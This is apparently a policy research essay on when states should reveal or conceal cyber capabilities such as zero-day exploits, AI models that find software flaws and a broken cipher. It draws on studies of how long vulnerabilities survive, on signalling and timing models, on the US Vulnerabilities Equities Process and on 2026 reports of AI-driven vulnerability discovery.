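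WannaCry shows how long it can take to install a patch. Microsoft had released one for the flaw about two months earlier, but many machines still lacked it when the worm spread.

A state that is signalling gets less benefit from this delay than one attacking in secret. An ordinary victim can take months to notice an attack, but A has already alerted B by admitting to the crane attack. B still needs time to find the flaw, then write and install a fix. That may be long enough for the threat to hold if the blockade is due to start tomorrow, but not if A wants the threat to last through a year of tension.

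### How long zero-days lasted before capable AI

The best-known measurements date from 2017, before AI models were useful for this work. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY. They checked which of the underlying flaws had become public, then used survival analysis to estimate how long such flaws stay unknown. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate lifespans when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Over half the flaws were still unknown to the public in March 2016.

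Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw, with a plausible range for the average of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because other people already knew about them.

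They also measured rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's stock, though the rate varied widely from year to year. Over 90 days, the rate was under 1%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) produced higher figures using software makers' records of reported bugs. These records show a duplicate when two unconnected people report the same bug before the fix comes out. Among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had at least one duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones, but only two of 57 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL had one. An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automatic testing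 system had reported some bugs repeatedly.

The two studies probably got different results because different people were looking for the flaws. People who report bugs for a reward often use the same tools and compete for the same easy finds. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who look for flaws to exploit privately want different ones and more often search by hand. An intelligence service's stock is likely to be closer to BUSBY's. Neither study measured how often B's own spies have quietly found the same flaw, which is what A would most like to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this objection to the RAND figures, which count only flaws that became public. Herr and colleagues report that someone else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in a leaked set of NSA tools, a rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on so small and possibly unrepresentative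 a sample.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at the exploit seller Exodus doubted that exploits lasted so long, and put their average life closer to one year and the maximum at three.

The type of software may account for some of the disagreement. Tierney and colleagues estimated how long 233 known vulnerabilities had been usable, counting from the software's last major release before the flaw was reported until the patch came out. Flaws in desktop software averaged 126 days and those in industrial control systems 268 days, compared with 1,115 days for business infrastructure such as mail servers and routers. These figures underestimate how long secretly held vulnerabilities last, because the data include only flaws that someone reported. They still support Smeets's view that the type of vulnerability matters. Ablon and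 Bogart had found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long or short life, but their data included few vulnerabilities whose lives had ended.

Small differences in the yearly rate of loss add up. The table shows how much of a stock would survive if the same share disappeared every year. Herr and colleagues treat their figures as annual rates, and the 50% row only illustrates what AI might do.

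| Share lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all software) | 87% | 76% | 51% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| 50% (illustration) | 50% | 25% | 3% |

The top row overstates how much of a stock survives because it counts only rediscovery by others. Flaws also become unusable when programmers rewrite the code or the finder discloses them. In the RAND data, a quarter of exploits were gone within about a year and a half, so fewer than 75% can have lasted two years. The bottom row is less extreme than it looks. If exploits last a year on average, as the man from Exodus said, and the risk of losing one is constant, about 63% disappear each year.

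### What 2026 has added

Since AI models became good at finding flaws, the clearest signs of faster rediscovery have come from people who maintain open-source software. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Clemens Lang (2026) of the software company Red Hat wrote that several independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the period when developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. He agreed with another participant that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public.

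Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, replied that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were now reported more than once. That is well above any duplicate rate Herr and colleagues found, even for Android. The figure is one developer's impression of one project, and the cause may simply be that more people are looking for bugs, but it is consistent with Lang's experience.

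Bagnall added that each invalid report so far seemed to be invalid in its own way. A controlled test found a similar pattern. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) ran 300 repeated scans of the same JavaScript code. The models found the known flaws consistently, but their other reports varied a lot from run to run. Some of those other reports may be mistakes and some may be real flaws that a rival's model would miss, and A would very much want to know the proportions.

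Software makers are also fixing far more flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports that the US vulnerability database had recorded 45,207 flaws by 27 July 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and credited AI with the increase.

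These figures show how many patches makers release, which is only part of patching speed. Bagnall described engineers who seem to work full-time on planning upgrades of a cloud system, while small programs on their own workstations update automatically. A's way into a laptop may therefore disappear overnight, while its way into a port's control system survives until the next planned shutdown. Bagnall also noted that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch. Once a fix for the flaw A exploits is out, criminals may need only days to rebuild A's exploit and use it on ports that haven't installed the fix.

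Most of the vulnerabilities that AI finds don't seem to have been in anyone's arsenal. CyberScoop reported that the security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and saw attackers exploit 14 of them. That is 1.3%, the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. A cautious government would take limited comfort from this, because VulnCheck can count only detected exploitation and would miss any exploit that a state holds but has not used.

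### Showing the stock and showing the factory

A government that uses a cyberattack to stop a crane in B's ports reveals part of its stock of exploits. If it instead shows that its model can find and exploit flaws in unfamiliar software, it reveals its capacity to produce exploits without having to name any flaw in the ports' systems, so B's engineers learn that they have a problem but not where it is.

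Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis listed the short life of cyber capabilities and the speed with which states can regenerate them as separate features of cyber conflict. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considered how AI might alter each of the 48 features on their list and found the field too varied to say in general whether attackers or defenders would gain.

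AI could enlarge a team's stock of exploits by raising its output, but shrink it by increasing the share lost each year. A team that adds 20 exploits a year will eventually hold about 350 if 5.7% disappear each year, and about 40 if half do. If AI raised the team's output tenfold and also raised the yearly loss to half, the stock would settle at around 400. That is slightly more than the original 350, but half of the stock would be less than a year old.

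If a state can replace its exploits quickly, what it can make next month is a much better measure of its strength than what it made last year. Ablon and Bogart found that a working exploit took a median of 22 days to write once somebody had found the flaw. If a model can do it in an afternoon, the state can give up an exploit now and then without losing much, just as a state with a missile factory can use a missile in a test launch.

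It is tempting to conclude that AI has made disclosure cheap. There are two good replies to this.

### The factory ages too

Production capacity impresses B only while B lacks it, and B may soon have it too. The security company Forescout tested 50 AI models, including open-source and underground ones. In 2026 half could produce working exploits on their own, whereas 93% of models had failed at developing exploits a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. One of the two most capable models was Chinese. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks, and Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user.

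The fading of A's lead is bad for A, but disclosure adds to the harm only if it speeds up the fading. Suppose A's lead would last six months if it kept quiet and five if it disclosed the capability. Disclosure then shortens the lead by one month. If B's laboratories were already working as fast as they could, disclosure would not shorten it at all, and A would give up only a secret that was about to lose its value. The first government to show that something is possible gives away more than later ones. By late 2026, with test results for commercial models freely available, B learns little about what AI can do from another such announcement.

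### Two models, one flaw

The reply based on shared flaws is more serious, because A can then lose exploits without revealing any of them. Suppose A holds 100 exploits for software that B uses. If A shows one, it loses that one and perhaps a few similar ones. If A instead announces what its model can do, B's software makers may be alarmed enough to run a comparable model over their own code. If a third of what they find matches A's stock, the rate at which Samba's reporters now match each other, A loses about 33. Stopping the crane would probably have used up fewer.

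How quickly A recovers depends partly on how many flaws are left. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that if flaws are dense, patching one hardly matters. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 filed 112 reports on Firefox in two weeks, even though experts had reviewed its code for many years. HackerOne makes money from finding vulnerabilities, so it has a reason to think there are plenty, but the Firefox result would be unlikely if almost no flaws remained.

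The overlap between two searchers' finds gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist, by the method ecologists use to count fish. If A and B each find 100 flaws independently and five are the same, there are about 100 × 100 ÷ 5, or 2,000, in total. If 33 are the same, there are only about 300. The method assumes that the searches are unrelated, but models trained on similar data tend to find the same flaws. An overlap of 33 may therefore mean only that such models can readily find about 300 flaws, with many more beyond their reach. Either way, A is most likely to lose the flaws that were easy to find. It will keep longest those it found with a better model than B's or with experts guiding the search.

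Even that part lasts only until B gets an equally good model, and then much of it may be lost at once. The table is based on a steady yearly loss, but software makers with a strong new model could eliminate in a month exploits that would once have lasted years. A's planners could enter a crisis believing they had 100 working exploits and find they had 40.

Disclosure still does less harm to A's capability if defenders were going to search for the flaws anyway. Microsoft and Oracle look for flaws without any prompting from A, so a general announcement adds little to the danger for A's exploits in common software. But few people use port control systems, and perhaps nobody has yet pointed a strong model at them, so mentioning ports tells B where to start looking.

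AI therefore lets a state show that it can produce exploits while giving up little, provided that the display is general and rivals already know such things are possible. AI helps much less with threatening a particular target, which A needs to do to stop the blockade.

### Is any of this new to the strongest states?

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks people have exaggerated the effect of Mythos, and attributes part of the alarm to a public relations campaign for rules that would favour the industry. He says Mythos makes it cheaper to find and exploit flaws, which already number in the thousands. In his view, the leading cyber powers, including Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Israel, have probably had similar capabilities for years, at greater expense. They employ thousands of hackers, and their attacks succeed so often that cheaper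 ones would add little. Advanced criminal groups would operate on a larger scale, but the main beneficiaries would be countries and criminals who lacked the skills before.

Lewis gives no direct evidence that intelligence services had Mythos-like capabilities, and an outsider would struggle to find any. His claim is plausible, though, and Ablon and Bogart had concluded in 2017 that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. If Lewis is right, B learns little from A's display of a strong model when both are leading powers, because B has assumed for years that A could get into some of its systems. A weaker state has more to gain from a display, since its rivals may doubt that it has any capability.

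Cost still matters more for signalling than Lewis's argument suggests. He mainly asks how much more damage attackers will do, and since they already succeed so often, he has good reason to expect little change. But a state deciding whether to reveal an exploit needs to know how soon it can replace it. If each working weapon takes millions of dollars a year to maintain, as the Marine Corps estimates imply, giving one up is a serious decision. If it took a small fraction of that, a state could give weapons up routinely.

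Lewis also expects states to exploit the flaws that AI finds before anyone can patch them, planting hidden code in rivals' networks for later use. A patch closes the way in but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. A state can therefore use short-lived exploits, which AI now makes quickly, to gain footholds that may last for years. It can replace the exploits, but it would lose the footholds by revealing them.

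## When to reveal and when to conceal

States should treat footholds that take years to replace differently from exploits that a model can replace in days. Scholars have proposed several ways to decide which secret capabilities a state should reveal. Most had submarines, aircraft or missiles in mind, and none wrote about AI models that find software flaws, so their advice needs some adapting.

### Could A replace it, and could B respond?

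A clandestine capability, such as a secret method of finding submarines, works only or best while rivals do not know its details. Green and Long concluded in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that, in peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal such a capability if they have another way to do the same job and if the rival may fail to find a countermeasure. They had applied these tests to Cold War cases in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017).

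CANOPY WING, an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s that Washington kept secret, fails both tests. According to East German intelligence sources, it could have disrupted Soviet command of nuclear forces. The United States had nothing else like it, and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses in its command system fairly easily once it knew about them.

After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted conversations between Soviet air defence units to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The intercepts were useful, but the United States had other sources like them. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and Green and Long think the Soviet air defence bureaucracy would probably have resisted.

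American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s is better evidence because the secret got out. Officials had hidden their success for fear that the Soviets would build quieter submarines. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets did build quieter submarines, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost.

The Soviets also began keeping their submarines near home, where aircraft and ships could protect them. Better Western tracking gave them a reason to do this, and longer-range missiles made it possible (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*). An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) also listed Western success at hunting submarines as one likely reason for new Soviet submarine types and deployments. A rival that cannot fix a weakness may therefore be able to work around it, as B could by running its cranes by hand.

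In CANOPY WING and the airliner case, both tests favour the same choice. With AI they will often conflict, because A's model makes any one exploit easier to replace, which favours disclosure, but a good model would speed up B's repairs, which favours secrecy. By these tests, A loses least by showing an exploit to a rival that has no strong model and updates its systems slowly.

### When the rival copies it, or spends money on it

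In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk of diffusion, the spread of a technology to others. If state B copies state A's capability, it can do A more harm than if it develops a countermeasure, which only puts A back where it started. A then has to defend itself against its own invention, and could end up worse off than if it had never had the capability, especially if it depends on computers more than B does.

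Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that a state can reveal a capability to make a rival spend heavily on an unproductive counter. He proposes that the state consider how much the rival thinks the capability matters, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how fast the rival can produce a counter, how much effort that will take, and how easily the revealing state can take the next step. The last of these favours a state whose model can quickly produce another exploit.

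Mahnken also suggests revealing obsolete weapons to get some use out of them. The cyber equivalent is an exploit that is about to stop working. If A learns that the maker of the crane software will release a patch next month, it can show B the exploit now and lose only a month's use of it, plus any use against ports that install the patch late. B will learn that A has been able to stop its cranes, perhaps for years, and may wonder what else A can do.

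Mahnken's idea of hinting at capabilities that don't exist works less well for cyber operations. If B realizes the hint is false, it will discount A's later claims, including the true ones. The defenses B buys against an imaginary attack also protect its networks against A's real ones, so B's spending may not be wasted.

### Revealing in the middle of a crisis

Green and Long wrote about peacetime. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a December 2024 report by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, examines when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. It was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its formal model has two players, an aggressor that wants to change the status quo and a defender that wants to preserve it. Neither knows exactly how strong or determined the other is, and both would rather get their way without war.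 Revealing a weapon helps a state if its rival revises its estimate of the military balance and backs down, but hurts it if the rival uses what it has learned to copy or counter the weapon. The report explains the model in words and gives no figures for these gains and losses, so readers cannot check how much its conclusions depend on them.

Jensen and colleagues give three reasons to reveal a cyber capability. One is to replace a show of force, such as sending an aircraft carrier. This works only if the state is much stronger than its rival realises, and the rival's intelligence services notice the weapon and understand what it means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state B is considering a blockade that state A wants to prevent. B thinks the blockade has a 60% chance of success, and values success at 10 and failure at −10, so it expects to gain 2. If A reveals its weapon and B's estimate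 falls to 40%, B expects to lose 2 and doesn't attempt the blockade.

When two states are about equally strong, one can reveal a weapon to make the other's leaders less likely to gamble. Jensen and colleagues draw on prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they feel they are losing. A government facing economic decline or plots at home may overrate its chances, and seeing the weapon should correct that view.

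This reason is the least convincing of the three. If B's leaders expect to lose 5 by doing nothing, they would still prefer a blockade with a 40% chance of success, because on average they would lose only 2. To deter them, A's display would have to push their estimate of success below 25%, and lower still if they enjoy risk.

A state can also reveal a weapon to compensate for a poor performance in another war. Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States would, because the war in Ukraine had lowered Western estimates of Russia's strength. But rivals can recognize that a state that has just looked weak has a strong motive to exaggerate, so its displays need better proof than usual. In cyber operations, better proof reveals more about the capability.

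### Waiting for higher stakes

A government must also decide whether to use a capability now or save it for when the stakes are higher. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for a "cyber resource", a way of exploiting a flaw in a particular target's systems. The model covers using the resource for spying or sabotage, so applying it to a display meant to impress a rival is an extension.

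Persistence is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years, so the best plan is to choose a threshold and act whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the resource is then

V = Pr × (G + wSV) + (1 − Pr) × wPV

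where Pr is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average stake when they do, P is persistence and S is stealth. The discount factor, w, makes a gain next year worth a little less than the same gain now. When the owner acts, it gets G plus whatever the resource will be worth if it survives. When it waits, it gets only the later value. Solving for V gives

V = Pr × G ÷ (1 − wP + Pr × w × (P − S))

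Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, and w is 0.9. An owner with a threshold of 3 acts on rolls of 3, 4, 5 and 6, which average 4.5. If persistence is 0.9 and stealth is 0.5, V is 3 ÷ 0.43, or about 6.98. The table gives V for every threshold, with stealth fixed at 0.5.

| Act on a roll of at least | Value if persistence is 0.9 | Value if persistence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | **6.36** |
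| 2 | 6.80 | 6.06 |
| 3 | **6.98** | 5.45 |
| 4 | 6.76 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 5.91 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.82 |

The owner should not use the resource on rolls of 1 or 2 when persistence is high. If persistence is 0.5, the resource is as likely to disappear when saved as when used, so the owner gains nothing by waiting and should act every year.

Real stakes are probably more lopsided than the rolls of a die, since a war matters far more than an ordinary year. If the six rolls are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold rises to a roll of 5 when persistence is high but stays at 1 when persistence is 0.5.

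Axelrod and Iliev's closest case to a display of capability is economic. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not do the same again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this leverage for a bigger dispute, because it would have lasted for years if unused and was bound to be lost once used.

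Axelrod and Iliev explain Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco differently. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed at once and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggested haste, and Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet. Under their model, stakes that high justify acting immediately. This explanation is hard to test, because an outsider can always say that a state that attacked early must have seen the stakes as high.

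"Timing of Cyber Conflict" (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) predicted that a growing market for zero-days would make unused exploits less likely to keep working, and so lead states to use them sooner. AI should have the same effect if it leads others to find the same vulnerabilities more often.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of what A loses by displaying an exploit. If showing the exploit to B destroys it, A loses what it would have been worth next year had A saved it, which is w × P × V. This is about 5.7 with persistence of 0.9 and about 2.9 with persistence of 0.5. Using the exploit quietly in the same year would have left A a chance of using it again, so the display has to achieve something that quiet use could not, such as preventing the blockade. Lower persistence reduces both the loss from a display and the threshold for using the exploit, so B should expect more displays and also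 worry about an attack.

### What silence can cost

Secrecy can hurt the state that keeps the secret. Mahnken cites the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that the French developed in such secrecy in the 1860s that they had few opportunities to work out how to use it, and it made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Green and Long describe classified war games in which the most secret weapons appear as what one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", because the organisers ask players to trust that they exist and will work. A minister in A who doesn't know about A's access to B's ports cannot take it into account when negotiating over the blockade.

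A secret capability also misleads the rival. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100 that they could divide, and a war would cost each side 10. B thinks the two are evenly matched, so it expects a war to win it 50 on average, or 40 after costs, and will refuse any offer below 40. But A has secretly broken into B's air defences and knows that B would win only 10 on average. A expects 90 from a war, or 80 after costs, so it will concede no more than 20, and no division satisfies both.

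If A told B the truth, B would repair its air defences. The two sides would be evenly matched again, and A could get no more than 60 from a deal. A does better by keeping quiet and fighting.

Concealment is most dangerous when a cyber capability targets nuclear weapons. States can show these weapons openly because a rival can do little to stop them, and *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that this openness helps to keep the peace. But an intrusion into the systems that carry nuclear warnings and launch orders is useful only while it stays hidden. CANOPY WING, a US program during the Cold War, reportedly included plans to imitate voices by computer and give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. If state A has secretly disabled state B's ability to retaliate, B will go on making threats it cannot carry out, and A will see no need to back down. B may then press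 a crisis much further than it would if it knew how weak it was.

B may also discover the intrusion. If it cannot undo the damage in time, it may back down or fire its remaining weapons before it loses them too. If it can undo the damage, the old balance returns, but B has learned something about A's intentions and the crisis may get worse. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous pair, because the strong state can probably get in and the weak one is less likely to notice.

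They describe the added risk of nuclear war as slight, and Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, emphasises how hard it is to gain covert, remote control of nuclear systems. Researchers largely agree that cyber operations create dangerous incentives for nuclear use, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargaming study, notes that they do not yet know which routes to a crisis are most likely. AI may make the intrusions easier. State A would then hold an advantage that it could not reveal without losing it, or hide without misleading State B, which is a good reason for A to stay out of B's nuclear systems altogether.

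### Before the crisis or during it

Researchers disagree about when to reveal a capability. Mahnken doubts that revealing a weapon during a crisis will outweigh the political aims behind the crisis, and he expects disclosure in peacetime to work better. Jensen and colleagues see good reasons to reveal during a crisis. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, the best time depends on how long the capability will last.

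In the port case, revealing the capability before B announces a blockade makes it easier for B to back down but also gives B more time to repair its software. Gartzke and Lindsay add that a bargain won with a temporary advantage may not last, since B can go back on it after fixing the flaw. A would probably do best to make its general ability known in peacetime and withhold any proof about the ports until the few days when B could not respond.

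Scholars also disagree about which capabilities to show. Green and Long would hide the ones that A cannot replace. But a display that substitutes for military force has to convince B that A is far ahead, and a capability that A can easily replace and B can soon match is unlikely to do that. Revealing the capabilities that would impress B most would often do A the most harm.

A state can sometimes reveal that a capability works while concealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter them. Holmes similarly argues that a navy can show that its missiles can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing the technical details.

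### How the United States decides about single flaws

The United States has a standing routine for software vulnerabilities, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the current charter in November 2017.

A US agency that finds a vulnerability unknown to the public normally has to submit it to the National Security Agency, which acts as secretariat and notifies the other agencies. A board drawn from the defence, intelligence, law enforcement and economic departments then tries to agree whether the government should tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that objects to the result can appeal to a higher level. The government aims to notify the maker within seven working days of a decision to disclose. If the board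 decides to keep a flaw, it reconsiders every year. Some flaws never reach the board, for example because an agreement with a foreign partner restricts what the government may do with them.

Board members consider how likely others are to find the flaw, which resembles scholars' question of persistence, and whether the government could get the same results by other means, which resembles Green and Long's test of uniqueness. They also ask how widely people use the software and how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw. The charter allows compromises, such as sharing advice on protection without describing the flaw, or telling allies about it in secret.

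The charter does not list deterring a rival among the board's considerations. The board chooses between repairing a flaw and exploiting it, so it has no obvious way to handle an official's proposal to show the flaw to B. It also reviews flaws one at a time and normally meets once a month. A government model that found several hundred serious flaws in a week would either overwhelm the board or force it to decide by category.

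Green and Long would like a single committee, with full-time staff, to oversee the most secret programmes of both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Such a committee would be better placed to decide on displays of capability, as long as it also heard from people responsible for defending the country's networks.

### An exploit, a model and a broken cipher

Suppose A holds three secrets: an exploit for B's crane software, a model that can produce such exploits, and a method of breaking an encryption system that governments and banks use around the world.

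A should not show B the exploit in ordinary times. B's engineers can repair the flaw, and B learns little if it already assumes that A has such exploits. A should instead use the exploit quietly, save it, or report it to the maker. Saving it is the least attractive of these options if AI has made rediscovery likely. Showing it makes sense if A has other ways into the ports, the blockade is days away, and B's port authority installs updates only during planned shutdowns. A is then warning B about one specific act, at a time when B can do little except switch to manual controls.

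A has better reasons to show the **model**. B cannot patch against a general ability to find flaws, and open-weight models will probably end A's lead within a year whether or not A reveals the model. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the model's persistence and stealth are both low and nearly equal, so A should act at once or expect little from acting later. Jensen and colleagues' requirement of a large gap in strength also favors acting early, because A meets it only in the early months.

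A model far ahead of anything public is different, because announcing it would give rivals and software makers much more to act on. Mahnken's question about the next step then matters most. A can reveal this model without giving up its lead if it has a still better one in training, but otherwise revealing it erodes that lead.

The **broken cipher** is the hardest of the three cases because Green and Long's two tests give opposite answers. A could hardly replace it, which favours secrecy, but the world would take years to move to new encryption, which favours disclosure. In most years, the value of quiet use makes secrecy the better choice. A can read B's messages every day without B noticing, so persistence and stealth are about the same. If both are 0.9 and the stakes are again the roll of a die, the break is worth 18.4. Announcing it would give up about 14.9 in future value, so the announcement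 would have to be worth that much more than a year of quiet reading. No roll of the die would make it worth that much, though a war might.

A loses less by announcing the break if other researchers are likely to find the same method soon. With persistence and stealth at 0.5, the loss falls to 2.9. A's own banks and ministries may also rely on the cipher, which would give A a reason to warn people apart from impressing B. In December 2026, American officials urged a faster switch to new encryption without publishing the discoveries behind their warning.

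Mathematicians everywhere would learn from even a vague announcement which cipher to attack. B's foreign ministry could move its most sensitive messages to another system within weeks, although A could still read whatever it had already recorded. Banks and hospitals in both countries would take years to replace the cipher. A would therefore lose its best source of intelligence while its own citizens were still exposed to anyone who rediscovered the method.

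## Ways to prove a capability without handing it over

Once A decides that B should know about an exploit, a model or a cipher it has broken, it has to choose how much proof to offer. It may want partial disclosure, revealing that a capability exists while withholding how it works. A press release would convince nobody and stopping a crane would use up the exploit, but several methods lie between the two. They prove different things, so A has to decide which of B's doubts it wants to remove.

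### Announcing a cyber command

State A can set up a military cyber command, publish a doctrine describing when it would attack, and let parliament debate the budget. State B then knows that A has staff, money and political permission, but learns nothing about any flaw in B's ports.

Scholars have often doubted that the threat of a cyberattack deters anyone, because a state that cannot identify its attacker will struggle to punish it. Kostyuk (2021), in *Deterrence in the Cyber Realm*, pointed out that this work had neglected what states do in public. In Kostyuk's model, a state splits limited resources between visible institutions and private capacity, the tools and access it keeps secret. Weak states put too much into visible institutions to look strong, and strong states do the same so that rivals don't take them for weak states pretending. Both end up with less real capacity than they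 could have had.

Suppose A has 100 to spend, a weaker state has 40, and B can see only what they spend publicly. The weaker state could spend all 40 on a headquarters and a recruitment campaign. To be sure B can tell them apart, A has to spend more than 40 publicly, which leaves less than 60 for the operators who would get into the ports.

AI probably makes these institutions less informative about capability. A command's headcount was a rough guide to its output when skilled people needed weeks to write an exploit. If models write most exploits, a unit of fifty with a good model may produce more than a command of five thousand without one. The existence of even a large command is also no evidence that it has a way into B's ports.

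### Letting the rival find the intruder

A can also let B discover that A has been inside B's networks. *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities*, a RAND Corporation report (Libicki, 2013), examines displays of this kind. Libicki starts from the premise that deterrence works only if others have a good idea of the possible reprisals, and that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate. According to a summary by ClearanceJobs (2013), brandishing should declare a capability, suggest that the state might use it in a particular situation, and indicate that it would really hurt.

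A's operators might leave a note on the port director's computer, or send the transport ministry a copy of one of its own unpublished memos. That declares the capability well, especially if another note appears a month after B cleans its network. It does less for the other two aims, because B cannot tell from a stolen memo whether A could stop a crane, and may not connect the message with the blockade unless it arrives during the preparations. B's engineers will also have strong reason to search the whole network, so A should expect to lose the foothold and the tools it used.

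The note also has to reach B's decision-makers. A technician who finds it may quietly delete it to avoid blame. If A signs the note, B can publish it as proof of a hostile intrusion, but if A leaves it unsigned, B may suspect a criminal gang or another rival.

A state can sometimes brandish a cyber capability without breaking into anything. Libicki suggests that a state can undermine a target's trust in its own data merely by hinting that it has corrupted them. If A lets B hear that it has altered some of the port's container records, B has to check millions of entries, and when it finds nothing wrong, it cannot be sure that it looked in the right place. The hint takes A almost no effort, but a state that had never had access to the port's systems could make the same hint, and B may realize this.

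How much such displays add depends on what B already believes. Libicki (2018) wrote in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that as long as other countries know the United States is capable of impressive cyber operations, reprisal by cyberattack is inevitably part of its deterrent. Washington only has to decide whether to emphasize this.

### Asking someone else to test it

A state can prove a capability through a certifier, a third party that tests it and vouches for the result. State A gives the certifier access to its model, and the certifier publishes what the model did and under what conditions. State B then learns about A's capacity to produce exploits without seeing any exploit for B's systems. The UK AI Security Institute tests models this way, although companies rather than states supply them.

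How much B should learn from a pass depends on how easily a weak model could have passed. Suppose B thinks A's model is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the certifier passes 95% of strong models and 10% of weak ones, a pass should raise B's estimate that the model is strong to about 90%. If the certifier is a friend of A's and passes half of the weak ones, a pass should raise it to only 66%. If A can take the strict certifier's test five times in private and publish only a pass, a weak model has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and a published pass should raise B's estimate to only 71%. The certifier could prevent this by announcing each test before it starts and publishing failures as well as passes.

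Anthropic's disclosures about its Mythos Preview model raised the same worry about selection. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's contractors had checked 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) objected that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and did not know how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable.

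According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), by 2 November outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. This answers much of the objection, but Anthropic hired the firms itself, and they had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, prioritizing severe ones. The rest may contain a higher share of false alarms.

Rival states also have trouble agreeing on a certifier. B might believe a British institute's findings about an American model, but not if it sees Britain as A's ally. B could instead do the testing itself. Its engineers could write a program that exists nowhere else, give it to A's diplomats in the morning and ask for a working exploit by the evening. A would reveal a sample of its technique but no flaws in real software, and the tight deadline would make it hard for A to use human experts instead of a model. But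 B has to agree to take part, and a government planning a blockade may refuse so that it can say it never believed the threat.

### Handing over flaws for repair

A could report several hundred serious flaws to the makers of widely used software. The makers can reproduce the flaws from the reports, so B doesn't have to trust A or a certifier.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, who had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws. The models had found more, but human review limited how quickly Anthropic could report them. A state that did the same would give rivals a recent lower limit on its capacity to find vulnerabilities.

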